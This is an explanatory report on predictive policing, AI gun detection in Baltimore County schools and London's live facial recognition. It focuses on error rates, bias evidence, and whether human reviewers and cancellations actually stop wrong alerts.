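The evidence that it reduced crime is weaker. Mohler and colleagues found about one fewer crime for every 1,000 minutes of patrol in the algorithm's boxes, or a 7.4% reduction at average patrol levels. The estimated effect for the analysts' boxes was about half as large and not statistically significant. But the trial randomized the maps, not the patrol time. Officers went to the boxes when they were not answering calls, so high-crime days could have left less time for patrols, producing some of the same pattern. Brantingham and colleagues later conceded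 that the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm reduced crime more than the analysts did. Five of the trial's seven authors were founders or advisers of PredPol, and the other two worked for the participating police forces.

In the follow-up study of arrests during the trial, the proportions of Black, Latino and white people arrested did not differ significantly between days with the algorithm's map and days with an analyst's. Total arrests in each division stayed about the same or fell slightly. Inside the boxes, arrests roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, which the study attributes to the higher crime rate there. Arrests per reported crime were similar in two divisions and lower in the third.

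This suggests that replacing an analyst with the algorithm did not make arrests more biased. The study can't show whether arrests were already biased, and it did not count stops and searches that ended without an arrest. The doubling did no harm to a model trained only on reports of burglary and vehicle crime, but a department that added arrests to the data would create a feedback loop, sending patrols back to where they had just made arrests.

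*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023), a study from outside the company, examines an unnamed US jurisdiction of more than a million people, where police added two kinds of burglary to PredPol's inputs in November 2019. The software kept calculating boxes from the old inputs in the background, so Jabri could compare boxes that police received with similar ones they would have received without the change.

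Sending police to a box reduced serious property and violent crime by about three crimes per 1,000 boxes, with no sign that the crime moved to nearby areas. It also widened the gap between arrests of Black and white people for serious violent crime and in traffic incidents. There were some signs that police recorded more traffic incidents in the boxes. Patrols therefore tend to reduce the records of serious crime that would lead the software to send police back, but they may increase records of offenses that officers find at their own discretion. This makes choosing which crimes to feed into the software a more effective human control than choosing to skip a box.

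### The inspector general's review in Los Angeles

In August 2018 the Los Angeles Police Commission, which oversees the LAPD, asked its inspector general to review the department's data-driven programs. By then PredPol was available across the city to predict locations of vehicle theft and theft from vehicles. In *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), the inspector general tried to establish how much time officers spent in the predicted locations and whether crime fell as a result.

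The department's records of patrol time contradicted each other. One system relied on officers to enter a code when they arrived at a box and again when they left. Another used the GPS units in their cars. In the Devonshire area, the first system recorded 3,877 hours in a year and the second recorded 901. In Harbor, the figures were 9 and 373. Citywide, the first system showed 41% more patrol time in 2018 than in 2017, while vehicle-related crime fell by 3%. Because the data were so inconsistent, the inspector general drew no conclusion about whether PredPol worked.

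The GPS data for January 2019 showed 24,247 visits to 1,359 boxes. About 74% of the visits lasted less than a minute, so most were probably cars driving through. The box with the most visits, 458 in the month, contained a police facility. The system recorded five visits of more than 10 hours, although the officers had mostly logged other locations.

The review notes that these findings suggest most boxes had little effect on the people living in them. But the records did not link stops or arrests to the boxes where they occurred, so nobody could tell what happened during the longer visits. The same gaps would have made it hard to apply the urn model's correction, which requires knowing where patrols went.

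The inspector general recommended that the LAPD reconcile its records, keep police facilities out of the boxes, publish regular figures and seek independent evaluations. For a separate program that scored individuals, the inspector general also recommended telling people that police had selected them and letting them appeal. The inspector general proposed neither measure for people living in the boxes, so a resident whose street kept appearing on the map would still have had no individual remedy.

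In October 2019 the department announced a manual, periodic reports and a new unit to oversee data-driven policing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD changing controversial program that uses data* (2019). Officers would also stop using their computers to log time spent in the boxes, which ended an unreliable record but also removed the officers' own account of when they were following a prediction. The commission approved the changes 3–0 after police cleared protesters from the room. One commissioner did not take part because her nonprofit had accepted $7,500 from the company in 2014, a donation she had not disclosed at earlier meetings.

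The LAPD had expected to measure the results in early 2020. Instead, it stopped using PredPol that April. BuzzFeed News quotes a memo attributing the decision to the financial effects of the COVID-19 pandemic, and The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020) reports that the police chief, Michel Moore, cited projected costs of hundreds of thousands of dollars. A year earlier, the company had been supplying the software free. Hamid Khan of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, which had campaigned against the program for years, credited community organizing. The department never officially attributed the withdrawal to the software's performance or effects.

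### Plainfield: predictions that nobody followed

Journalists had more success checking PredPol's predictions, partly because the company left the data on an unsecured cloud server. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) found that across 38 jurisdictions, the software disproportionately selected neighborhoods with more low-income, Black and Latino residents. In Haverhill, Massachusetts, for example, it recommended patrols in neighborhoods with three times the city's average Latino population.

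To test the software's accuracy, The Markup needed predicted locations that police had not visited, because a patrol might have prevented the crime. Plainfield, New Jersey, was ideal because its police had bought the software and supplied it with data but, according to officials, rarely, if ever, used it to direct patrols. Between February 25 and December 18, 2018, the software made 23,760 predictions. Officers visited the predicted location at the predicted time in only 129 cases, and officials said those visits were coincidences.

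The Markup counted a prediction as correct if police later recorded the right type of crime at the right place and time. It used boxes 600 feet wide to allow for imprecise addresses.

| Type of crime | Predictions without a patrol | Correct predictions | Reported crimes | Reported crimes predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery and aggravated assault | 5,722 | 0.6% | 139 | 20 |
| Burglary | 10,104 | 0.1% | 116 | 8 |

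The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) emphasizes that fewer than 1% of the software's predictions were correct. That figure makes the software look worse than it was, because it made 80 predictions a day in a city that recorded about one crime a day of the types it predicted. Even if each of the 336 recorded crimes of those types had matched exactly one prediction, only 1.4% of the predictions would have been correct.

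The share of crimes that the software anticipated is a fairer measure, but it was still just 10% (34 of the 336), which The Markup considers only slightly better than chance. The analysis could not include unreported crimes, so some predictions may have been right without anyone knowing. The crime reports also did not show whether a patrol or a member of the public had reported each incident, which a department would need to know to correct for a feedback loop.

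Plainfield's officers overrode almost all of the system's predictions by not using them. This protected residents from bad predictions, but the company and its other customers did not learn from it that the predictions were bad. The system continued to produce 80 prediction boxes a day.

Geolitica did not respond to The Markup's findings. By October 2023 it was planning to close at the end of the year, and SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, had hired its engineers. SoundThinking said it had not bought the prediction model's source code, but it was moving Geolitica's customers to a similar product of its own, so those police departments could keep using place-based prediction once Geolitica closed.

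## A cancelled gun alert at Kenwood High School

When Plainfield's police ignored a prediction, nothing happened, because the software only marked squares on a map. Public schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, use software that looks for guns and alerts people who can summon armed officers. On October 20, 2025, school safety staff canceled one of its false alerts within about two minutes. Seventeen minutes after the cancellation, police arrived anyway and searched four teenagers at gunpoint.

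### From the alert to the search

Taki Allen, 16, was waiting outside Kenwood High School with three friends after football practice. Omnilert's software picked him out on a school camera and classified the bag of Doritos he was holding as a possible gun. It put the probability at 90%, according to the students' later legal complaint, as described in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*.

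A person on Omnilert's monitoring team then checked the image. Company spokesperson Blake Mitchell told The Baltimore Banner that the team had verified it because it closely resembled someone holding a gun (Griffin, 2025). Within seconds, the team sent the school district the image, a short video and the camera's location.

According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the alert went out at 7:04 p.m. Between 7:05 and 7:06, the district's executive director of school safety, its school safety manager and a police officer who works with the schools reviewed and canceled it. The students' complaint adds that all three recognized the object as a bag of chips, and that the system automatically sent a cancellation notice to everyone who had received the alert.

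At 7:17 the principal, Kate Smith, reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. According to the complaint, she sent him a screenshot of Allen. It was after school hours, so he called the local precinct, which dispatched officers at 7:21. The first arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

At least six police cars came, and many of the officers had drawn their guns. They made the four teenagers kneel, handcuffed them, and searched them and their belongings. About three minutes after detaining them, the officers noticed a blue Doritos bag in a trash can, according to PC Gamer's *Multiple police cars showed up to a school*. One officer thanked the students for not running away, since "that would have been a real problem," according to the complaint quoted in The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint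 After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips*.

### Who could cancel an alert

Omnilert's software searches frames from the district's existing cameras for people and the objects around them. The district says it has more than 7,000 cameras, while the state's inspector general for education, who investigated the incident, put the number at 9,500. In a press release about another Maryland district, Omnilert says its product also looks for physical behavior consistent with gun violence, so a gun-like shape is only part of what it assesses.

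The district gave its Department of School Safety the power to validate or cancel an alert. Many other people received the same messages but did not have that power.

| Who | What they received | What they were supposed to do |
|---|---|---|
| Omnilert's monitoring team | Images that passed the software's threshold | Discard or forward them |
| Department of School Safety | The alert, with images and video | Validate it and notify police, or cancel it |
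| Principals and other school staff | Alerts and cancellations, for awareness | Take any concerns to the safety department |
| Police on the notification list | Alerts and cancellations | Respond if the safety department validated the alert |

Fifteen people received the Kenwood notification, five from the school system and ten from the police department, according to The Baltimore Banner. The complaint attributes this to the district's settings, which sent alerts to administrators and police as soon as Omnilert's team approved them. They were therefore told of a possible gunman before the people responsible for deciding had looked at the picture.

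Matthews (2026) reports in *What is Omnilalert?* that the inspector general found Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts that then reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required notifying police. Together, these figures mean that fewer than 1 in 2,500 of the software's original detections required notifying police.

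The students' lawyers say more than 99% of the district's alerts were false, which is a slight overstatement because some were for replica weapons or other objects that deserved a closer look. Even so, a system like this depends on its reviewers and on everyone else finding out what they decided.

### Why the cancellation changed nothing

Smith received the alert as a text message with a link to the video, which she opened and paused to enlarge the image. Three people had already examined the evidence, but the cancellation came in a separate text message. The inspector general found that someone zooming in on the student's hand on a phone could overlook that message.

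According to The Baltimore Banner's account of the inspector general's report, Smith noticed the cancellation only after she had watched the video, tried to contact safety staff and spoken to police, who told her that officers had cleared the school grounds. The complaint states that she opened the original alert more than ten minutes after the cancellation. If so, the cancellation was already on her phone when she opened the alert, but the alert still looked current.

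The students' lawyer, Lon Engel, says in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips* that Smith overrode the cancellation, and asks whether she had the authority to do so. But the inspector general's account suggests that she didn't know the alert had been cancelled. Either way, her report had the same effect as validating the alert, a power the district had reserved for its safety department.

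It is also unclear what Smith was supposed to do. Two days after the incident, a district spokesperson said that she had followed protocol by alerting the resource officer. In an update six days later, the district said that principals were notified for awareness only, and told administrators to take concerns directly to the executive director of school safety or the executive director of schools. A principal who had heard only the first explanation could reasonably have alerted the resource officer again.

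The officers who drove to the school may not have known how uncertain Smith was. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which summarizes an Ars Technica article, reports that Smith told the resource officer the object "might not" be a weapon. The officers were responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. The complaint alleges that they also had the picture of Allen but did not look at it before drawing their guns.

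The police department had enough information to stop the response. Ten of its people were on the notification list, and one of its sergeants had helped to cancel the alert. But the call came to the precinct through the resource officer, outside the system that had sent the cancellation. According to WMAR-2 News, the inspector general found that the district loses control of alert notifications once police become involved, and that its procedures allowed canceled alerts to reach police as potential active threats.

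The three reviewers rejected an alert that the software had scored at 90% and a human monitor had approved, so automation bias does not explain this failure. Their override was correct and fast, but to prevent the search it also had to reach everyone who had received the alert and stop them from acting on it without first checking with the safety department. The Plymouth police faced a similar limit when they could suppress a faulty plate entry for their own officers but not for the next town's. But in Baltimore County, the override failed even though the cancellation went to the same people as the alert.

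According to the district, nobody took further action in Omnilert after the cancellation, and the event was listed there as resolved. An auditor who relied on that log would miss the problem and see only a false alert that reviewers had caught in two minutes. The rest of the incident took place in phone calls and messages, and in events recorded by the officers' body cameras.

### The inspector general's findings

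Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education opened its investigation after several complaints, including claims that the software targeted disadvantaged students and students of color. The office sent its report to the superintendent in November 2025.

The report concluded that the software had reacted to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand, and had not simply mistaken a blue chip bag for a gun. His hand was near his hip or pocket and held something that extended slightly beyond his fingers. The object's reflective surface also contributed. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software analyzes a moving object and not a person's race or gender.

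That reasoning rules out one kind of bias, in which the software uses race as an input. But a detector that never receives a person's race can still perform worse on dark skin or in the lighting at particular schools. Investigators would have to compare error rates between groups of students to find out whether false alerts are equally common for everyone.

Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, rejected the finding and told The Baltimore Banner that he still believed racial bias had played a part. He was skeptical of using the technology on Black people, especially those with dark skin, and asked whether the principal would have alerted the authorities if Allen and his teammates had been white. No one can answer that question by examining the software. The Public Justice Center (2025), a Maryland legal advocacy group, also focused on the adults' decisions and pointed out that Black students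 make up 39% of the district's enrollment but receive 62% of its suspensions. Those figures are a reason to investigate the decision to call police, but they don't show why Smith made it.

The district told investigators that it had trained administrators and principals in person to use Omnilert before switching it on. The inspector general could not verify this because the district provided no attendance logs. There had been only a few meetings about the alerts and no individual training. UA.News reports that Smith had received no Omnilert training at all.

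The inspector general made three main recommendations. The safety department should review how many people receive alerts. Staff should use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. And the district should hold training twice a year for its executive staff and the county police.

The district promised to adopt the recommendations, while maintaining that the report confirmed what it had already told the public. It said it had retrained all administrators and its police partners that November and reminded resource officers of the procedures for after-school hours. These changes should make a cancellation harder to miss, but they rely on people remembering the rules and do not by themselves prevent a precinct from sending officers to a cancelled alert.

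### Whether the system worked as designed

Omnilert said after the incident that its system had "operated as designed" by detecting a possible threat and sending it to humans for review. The superintendent, Myriam Rogers, also said in CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* that the program had done what it was supposed to do. Mitchell maintained that the object still looked like a gun to most people, even when they knew it wasn't one. He would not release the image, citing the company's privacy policy. Allen, who said police had shown it to him, thought it looked like a bag of chips.

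The company's statement is accurate about the first two minutes. But the design also included the long list of recipients and the separate text message that Smith missed, and both contributed to the harm. The district made some of those choices, so it is hard to attribute the failure to the company or the district alone.

Charles County, another Maryland district, uses the same product but sends alerts only to its security team, which reviews them before involving police. Jason Stoddard, who runs the team, told Griffin that "principals are not security experts" and that limiting how many people see alerts can prevent miscommunication. When a camera flags a child with a toy gun, he can usually send the principal a picture and ask who the child is.

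The drawback of Charles County's arrangement is that, in a real attack, the people inside a school may need a warning before a central office finishes its review. One compromise would be to warn the principal immediately but have police dispatchers confirm any gun alert with the safety department before treating it as active.

Omnilert considers a missed gun the worst possible outcome, so it has a reason to send doubtful images to reviewers. In January 2025 its software was running at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, when a 17-year-old shot and killed a fellow student, Josselin Corea Escalante, and then himself. The system raised no alert before the gunfire. The company has said the gunman was not close enough to the cameras, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief*.

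Antonyous Henin, a student injured at Antioch, sued Omnilert and the system's installer on May 1, 2026. According to NewsChannel 5, he alleges that the company advertised "unparalleled reliability" and added warnings about false alerts and the need for human verification only after the shooting.

### The students' lawsuit

Soon after the search, Allen told a local television station that the school had not apologized to him. "They just told me it was protocol," he said, according to Tangermann's *An AI Mistook a Doritos Bag for a Gun*. The district offered counseling. By late November 2025, Allen was in therapy and avoided the benches where police had detained him.

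On November 17, 2026, he and the three friends filed suit in Baltimore County Circuit Court against Omnilert, Smith, the county, the school board, the executive director of school safety and police officers. They allege unreasonable search and seizure, negligence and false imprisonment, among other claims, and seek damages. According to messages quoted in the complaint, the resource officer told Smith after the search that it had been a bag of chips, and she replied, "Bwahahaha, thanks for checking." No court has ruled on the allegations, and the school district and police declined to comment.

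Omnilert's response was more apologetic than its statements a year earlier. It told WMAR-2 News that the incident should not have happened and that it was truly sorry for the students' fear. It also said that "a canceled alert must stay canceled," but added that everyone who received the alert had been notified of the cancellation. The inspector general's finding that a recipient could easily overlook that notification weakens this defense.

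In February 2026 Montgomery County, another Maryland district, announced a pilot of VOLT AI, a rival to Omnilert's product. The Baltimore Banner's *AI-powered weapons detection system coming to county schools* reports that VOLT AI's founder, Dmitry Sokolowski, did not believe an incident like Kenwood's would happen with his system, because a person investigates each detection before it goes to the school or a 911 center. Omnilert's monitoring team had performed that check at Kenwood and approved the image. A second group of reviewers then correctly cancelled the alert, but police still came.

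The students are also asking the court to bar the district and police from using Omnilert until they have adequate training and verification procedures, including a way to keep officers from responding to an alert that somebody has already cancelled. The district's $2.6 million contract with the company runs until 2027.

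## Live facial recognition in London

The cancellation at Kenwood failed because people away from the screen acted on the original alert. When the Metropolitan Police (the Met) scan faces in London, the officers who check an alert are usually near the person flagged and can cancel it by letting that person walk on. But by then people have made most of the important choices, including who is on the watchlist, where the cameras stand and how similar two faces must be to trigger an alert.

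The Met's rules for these choices are in a policy it adopted on September 11, 2024. The High Court upheld the policy in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), and the judgment describes it in detail.

### Choosing the street and the names

Police may scan faces in crime hotspots, at events or national infrastructure that need protection, or where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person will appear. Nearly all deployments in 2026 were in hotspots.

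To find the hotspots, the Met divides London into a fixed grid of hexagons, each 400 meters from corner to corner. Analysts score every hexagon by the number of crimes over three years, the harm they caused and the number of days on which they happened, then adjust the score for neighboring hexagons. The policy defines a hotspot as a small area where the crime rate, or the rate at which crime is rising, is in the top quarter for the local police command. Every command has hotspots because this is a ranking, like PredPol's daily top 20.

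The officer applying for a deployment names the main types of crime in the hotspot, such as theft or drug offenses. The watchlist can then include people whom local police suspect of those offenses and people under related court orders. It can also include anyone the Met suspects of a serious crime, anyone wanted by the courts, and violent or sexual offenders under special supervision. People in these three groups need no connection with the area.

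Most people on each watchlist are probably not local suspects. On January 6, 2026, the watchlist for Ilford, in east London, had only nine more entries than the one for Harrow, in the northwest, according to the Metropolitan Police table of deployments. Similar totals don't prove that the same people were on both lists, but it would be surprising if two areas so far apart had almost equal numbers of local suspects. A statistician at the Equality and Human Rights Commission calculated that a deployment finds an average of 0.06% of the people on its watchlist, or about nine from a list of 15,537.

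### From a score to a stop

The similarity score needed for an alert was 0.6 from January 2020 until June 2024 and 0.62 for two weeks that July. Since then it has been 0.64.

A longer watchlist also produces more false alerts, because every extra name is another face that a stranger might resemble. The National Physical Laboratory tested the Met's software at a threshold of 0.6. The software falsely matched about 1 passer-by in 60,000 with 1,000 people on the list, and 1 in 6,000 with 10,000 people.

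If a face does not match, the software immediately deletes its template and blurs the face on the operator's screen. This protects passers-by but prevents the operator from spotting a wanted person whom the software has missed. If a face does match, trained engagement officers compare the camera image with the watchlist photograph and decide whether the match is plausible. They must consider whether something about the person, the system or the surroundings could have caused a mistake. Laboratory studies show that people often misjudge unfamiliar faces, and the EU's AI Act generally requires two people to confirm such a match.

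Under the policy, an alert must not lead automatically to a stop, and is not enough by itself to justify an arrest, search or detention. But the policy also sets a "general expectation" that, subject to their check, these officers will speak to the person, so an officer who lets someone go departs from the usual course.

Officers at least have time to look at each alert. In Croydon on April 16, 2026, one of the busiest deployments of the year, they received 18 alerts in just under two and a half hours. That is about one every eight minutes, compared with about two a minute for the reviewers in Cannes.

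### Who can refuse a deployment or end it

A group chaired by a deputy assistant commissioner decides which hotspots get the cameras. The authorizing officer then considers a written application, with assessments of the likely effects on the community, equality and data protection. The officer must refuse if a less intrusive method would achieve the same result, or if the benefits do not justify the interference with people's rights.

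During a deployment, the Silver Commander, who has tactical command, has "absolute discretion" to suspend or end it. A more senior Gold Commander must ensure that it remains necessary and proportionate. Engagement officers can reject an alert, but only their commanders can stop the whole operation.

All of these people work for the Met, so outsiders depend on its records to judge how they use their powers. Officers must log the planning and execution of each deployment. But when asked how it had decided not to use facial recognition at a large march in September 2025, the Met replied that its policy does not require a record of a decision not to deploy. It is therefore hard to know how often anyone in the force decides against a deployment. The Met also deletes each watchlist within 24 hours and normally deletes the footage within 31 days.

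### Shaun Thompson's stop

On February 23, 2024, Shaun Thompson was going home from a shift with Street Fathers, a group whose volunteers try to keep young people away from violence. As he passed the cameras near London Bridge station, the software matched him with his brother, and police questioned him. A court had issued a warrant for the brother's arrest for breaching bail, after he was accused of seriously injuring Thompson.

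According to the judgment, the officers doubted that Thompson was the man on the watchlist, but still questioned him and made him prove his identity. When he refused to let them take his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. Big Brother Watch's *Met Police face major legal challenge over use of live facial recognition* says the stop lasted almost 30 minutes and that officers repeatedly demanded fingerprint scans although he had shown them several identity documents. In Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy* (2026), Thompson says his bank cards and passport did not convince the officers.

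The judgment is less clear about what ended the stop. It says that officers confirmed his identity from a photograph of his passport on his phone, and that they let him go after considering information about his brother on the Police National Computer. Both can be true if the officers saw the photograph but did not accept it until they had checked the database.

The officers doubted the match from the start, but they still put the burden on Thompson to prove that he was somebody else. If the alert was only a suggestion, their doubts should have prompted them to look for better evidence, starting with the documents he offered. Instead, they threatened him for refusing to give fingerprints. He later described the experience as "stop and search on steroids" in BBC News' *'Facial recognition tech mistook me for wanted man'*.

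The Met had set its threshold at 0.6 that day. A higher one might not have helped, because brothers can look very alike. A note on the watchlist entry that the wanted man had a similar-looking brother might have helped more, especially as Thompson was part of the same criminal case.

Thompson sued in May 2024 with Silkie Carlo, the director of the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, who had witnessed the stop. The Met had begun reviewing its policy in March and replaced it in September. In December 2024 the claimants agreed to withdraw their challenge to the old policy, and the Met agreed to pay Thompson a settlement. Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight* revealed the payment after the 2026 ruling on the new policy. The judgment gives no amount. Because of the settlement, no court decided whether the officers had acted lawfully.

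### False alerts per face and per alert

The Met's latest annual report covers September 2024 to September 2025. *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Jacques, 2025) reports that 203 deployments produced 2,077 alerts and 962 arrests. Ten of the alerts were false, out of more than three million faces scanned, and none of the ten led to an arrest.

The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) calls the false alert rate of 0.0003% "exceptionally low." This rate is the number of false alerts divided by the number of faces scanned, so it measures how likely the software is to select a passer-by by mistake. An officer looking at an alert needs to know how often alerts are wrong. Ten of the 2,077 alerts were false, or about 0.5%.

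Both figures are good, but they can be very far apart in a single deployment.

| Deployment | Faces | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face | False alerts per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual report, 2024–25 | over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.5% |
| Croydon, January 9, 2026 | 7,720 | 9 | 1 | 0.01% | 11% |
| Cricklewood, August 3, 2026 | 3,500 | 6 | 1 | 0.03% | 17% |
| British Transport Police pilot | over 500,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0002% | 100% |

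Scanning more people who are not on the watchlist makes the rate of false alerts per face scanned look better without making any alert more trustworthy. The Met's public table gives only this rate, although readers can calculate the share of alerts that are false from its columns.

The table also lists some alerts as true but unconfirmed. On Tottenham Court Road on April 23, 2026, police counted 12 of 14 alerts as confirmed and two as true but unconfirmed, and reported a false alert rate of 0%. That rate is too low if either unconfirmed alert was wrong.

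False alerts have nevertheless become much rarer since Thompson's stop. From January 1 to September 10, 2024, 2.1% of alerts were false, or one false alert for every 33,435 faces scanned. None of the 453 alerts during the rest of that year was false. The higher threshold is a likely reason, although it probably also led to more missed matches.

It is less clear how much the officers' checks add. The annual report lists ten people whom the software falsely matched. Police did not stop four of them and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. Officers may have rejected those four alerts or failed to reach the people in time, so they caught at most four of the ten mistakes before a stop. When more than 99% of alerts are correct, officers see very few mistakes and have little chance to learn to recognize them.

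### What observers found in 2019

Early results were much worse. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, of the University of Essex, watched six of the Met's trial deployments for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019). They could analyze 42 alerts. Officers rejected 16 and tried to stop the people in the other 26, but lost four of them in the crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, 14 had been wrongly matched to someone on the watchlist.

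In the Met's trials, 19% of the alerts were verifiably correct. The Met put its error rate for the same trials at about 1 in 1,000, which it calculated by dividing its errors by the number of faces scanned.

Fussey and Murray also observed a "presumption to intervene," meaning that officers tended to act on an alert before they had properly assessed it. The accuracy figures are now out of date because the Met has changed its software and its threshold. The finding about officers has held up better, since five years later the officers at London Bridge continued with a stop they had reason to doubt.

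### Bridges: who may be listed, and where

The European Convention on Human Rights allows police to interfere with private life only "in accordance with the law." This means police rules must be public and clear enough to prevent officers from making arbitrary decisions. In the first major case on live facial recognition, Ed Bridges argued that South Wales Police's rules did not meet this standard.

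The High Court rejected his claim in 2019, but the Court of Appeal partly reversed that decision in 2020. It found that the force's policies left too much to individual officers in two areas. The first was who could be on a watchlist. The court accepted objective categories, such as people suspected of an offense or wanted on a warrant, but one policy also allowed "other persons where intelligence is required," which could cover almost anybody. The second was where police could use the cameras, for which the policies set no criteria.

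The court did not write replacement rules. It also did not require police to limit watchlists to serious criminals, or to scan only where they had reason to expect a particular suspect. It said it was crucial that the software immediately deleted the data of people who did not match. It found the effect on Bridges negligible, since he was not on a watchlist and nobody had stopped him, and it gave that effect no extra weight even though many other people had experienced the same thing.

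### Thompson and Carlo: how much discretion is too much

The Met wrote its 2024 policy with these two gaps in mind, and Thompson and Carlo argued that it had not properly closed the second. They accepted that police could lawfully use facial recognition, but said the policy let officers put cameras in virtually any busy part of London and hope that someone on the list would pass.

They relied on Martin Utley, a professor at University College London, who estimated that 47% of the Met's area could count as a crime hotspot and another 38% was close enough to be a possible access route. The Met's figures were 25% for hotspots and 7.6% for the parts of them where it could physically deploy cameras. The definition probably explains some of the gap. An area qualifies if it is in the top quarter for either crime rate or increase in crime, so up to half of London could qualify. The Met also excluded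 private buildings, rivers and other unusable ground. When Utley limited his analysis to roads and paths, his combined total fell from 85% to 62%.

The judges refused to admit his reports because they thought the percentages were irrelevant. In their view, the test is whether officers have so much discretion that the policy's scope depends on their will instead of on the rules, however much of a city the policy covers. The judges contrasted the policy with an older counterterrorism power that let officers stop and search people on a hunch. The European Court of Human Rights found that power unlawful in 2010.

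The claimants also objected that letting police identify a hotspot partly from "operational experience" was too subjective. The Met replied that the phrase meant the force's collective knowledge of policing London, and the judges agreed. Officers could use that experience only to assess whether crime in a particular small area was in the top quarter.

The claimants mainly argued that the people on a watchlist need not have any connection with the place where it is used. Someone who lived and committed crimes in southwest London could be on a watchlist in the northeast. The Met's barrister accepted this for serious criminals, people wanted by the courts and supervised offenders. But she argued that the rules on people, places and purpose worked together, and that authorizing officers also had to judge whether each deployment was proportionate. The claimants thought the proportionality requirement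 merely restated the law. The judges disagreed because the policy sets out the assessment in three stages and gives practical examples, such as the greater privacy that people expect near a clinic or school. They dismissed the claim on April 21, 2026.

The judges' reasoning is weakest where they wrote that, if a watchlist can locate some people, adding others who have no link to the area makes no difference to the rights of innocent passers-by. The scan is the same however long the list is, but in the laboratory figures quoted in the same judgment, a list ten times longer produced ten times as many false matches. Thompson himself was falsely matched to someone in one of these categories, his brother, who was wanted by a court. The Met relies heavily on these categories, and the annual report shows that 549 of its arrests were of people wanted by the courts.

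### What the ruling left open

The judges decided only whether the policy was clear enough to be law. The claimants did not argue that the scanning was disproportionate. Page (2026) writes in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the case's narrow framing left significant questions unanswered.

The claimants suggested that police might discriminate by using the cameras disproportionately in areas where ethnic minorities live. The judges accepted that a policy with a discriminatory effect could fail the legal test, but said the claimants had "no more than faintly asserted" the risk. They therefore found that the argument did not undermine the policy, without examining whether deployments were in fact discriminatory.

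The evidence on the software's accuracy is mixed. A senior Met official told the court that the National Physical Laboratory had found no statistically significant differences by race or gender, and the claimants did not dispute this. But BBC News reported that eight of the ten people falsely matched in the annual report were Black. The Met says this imbalance is not statistically significant, but that depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were Black. At least eight of ten false alerts would involve Black people by chance about once in 18 times if the share were half, and about once in 2,400 times if it were a quarter. The make-up of the watchlist also matters, because the software is more likely to confuse people who look alike.

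The court also declined to consider permanent cameras, calling their future consequences speculation. The Met had already tested them in Croydon, where they scanned 470,000 people and raised one false alert, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. The Met now plans to install them in the West End and Soho. The policy requires officers to justify a deployment at a particular place and time, but that justification could become a formality if the cameras are always there.

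Thompson said after the ruling that he would appeal, and Big Brother Watch is campaigning for support. It is unclear whether he has received permission to appeal. The Met's policy remains lawful unless a higher court reverses the decision.

### A promised law and handheld cameras

In autumn 2026 the government promised to regulate police facial recognition through its Police Reform Bill. According to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*, deployments would have to be proportionate and based on intelligence, and police would need independent test results showing that their software was not biased. A new oversight body could pause deployments, which would give someone outside the police a power closer to the Silver Commander's, though they probably could not use it as quickly. The government has yet to explain who could access the data,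 how police could share it or how long they could keep it.

The existing data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has audited the Met. Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reports that the ICO rated live facial recognition "reasonable" overall, but found that the force did not refresh officers' training or officially record who had completed it. The Met defends its system mainly by saying that trained officers review every alert, so it should be able to show that they are trained.

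The audit did not cover the handheld version, known as operator-initiated facial recognition, because the Met was still developing it. In June 2026 the Met said on its website that it did not yet use the tool. An officer photographs someone on a mobile device and searches police images for a match. The officer selects the person and the software then suggests a name, whereas at the van the software selects the person. Rules about hotspots and watchlists would not control whom an officer chose to photograph.

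The quality of the stored images would matter just as much. Merseyside Police assessed the same kind of tool but have held off using facial recognition because about 300,000 of their mugshots are overdue for deletion.

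## Do human reviewers catch the system's mistakes?

Live deployments reveal little about how good reviewers are, because known mistakes are rare. The Met's ten false matches in a year are too few to judge its officers by. Psychologists instead deliberately show people mistakes and count how many they notice. Most of this research is about faces, and the best-known experiments are several years old. The software has improved much since then, but there is little reason to think people have become better at comparing faces.

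### Passport staff and lists of lookalikes

The Australian Passport Office uses facial recognition to catch people who apply for a second passport under another name. The software compares each new photograph with those of existing passport holders and shows staff the closest matches. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested how well people do this job. Participants saw an applicant's photograph above eight candidates. Half of the lists included an older photograph of the applicant, and all the other candidates were lookalikes that the software had picked from more than a million passport images. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the older photograph or answer that it was not there.

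| Group | Participants | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who review such lists in their daily work | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Someone who answered "not there" every time would never have caught a fraud but would have scored 50%, slightly more than the passport staff. Staff with many years in the job did no better than newcomers. Individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%.

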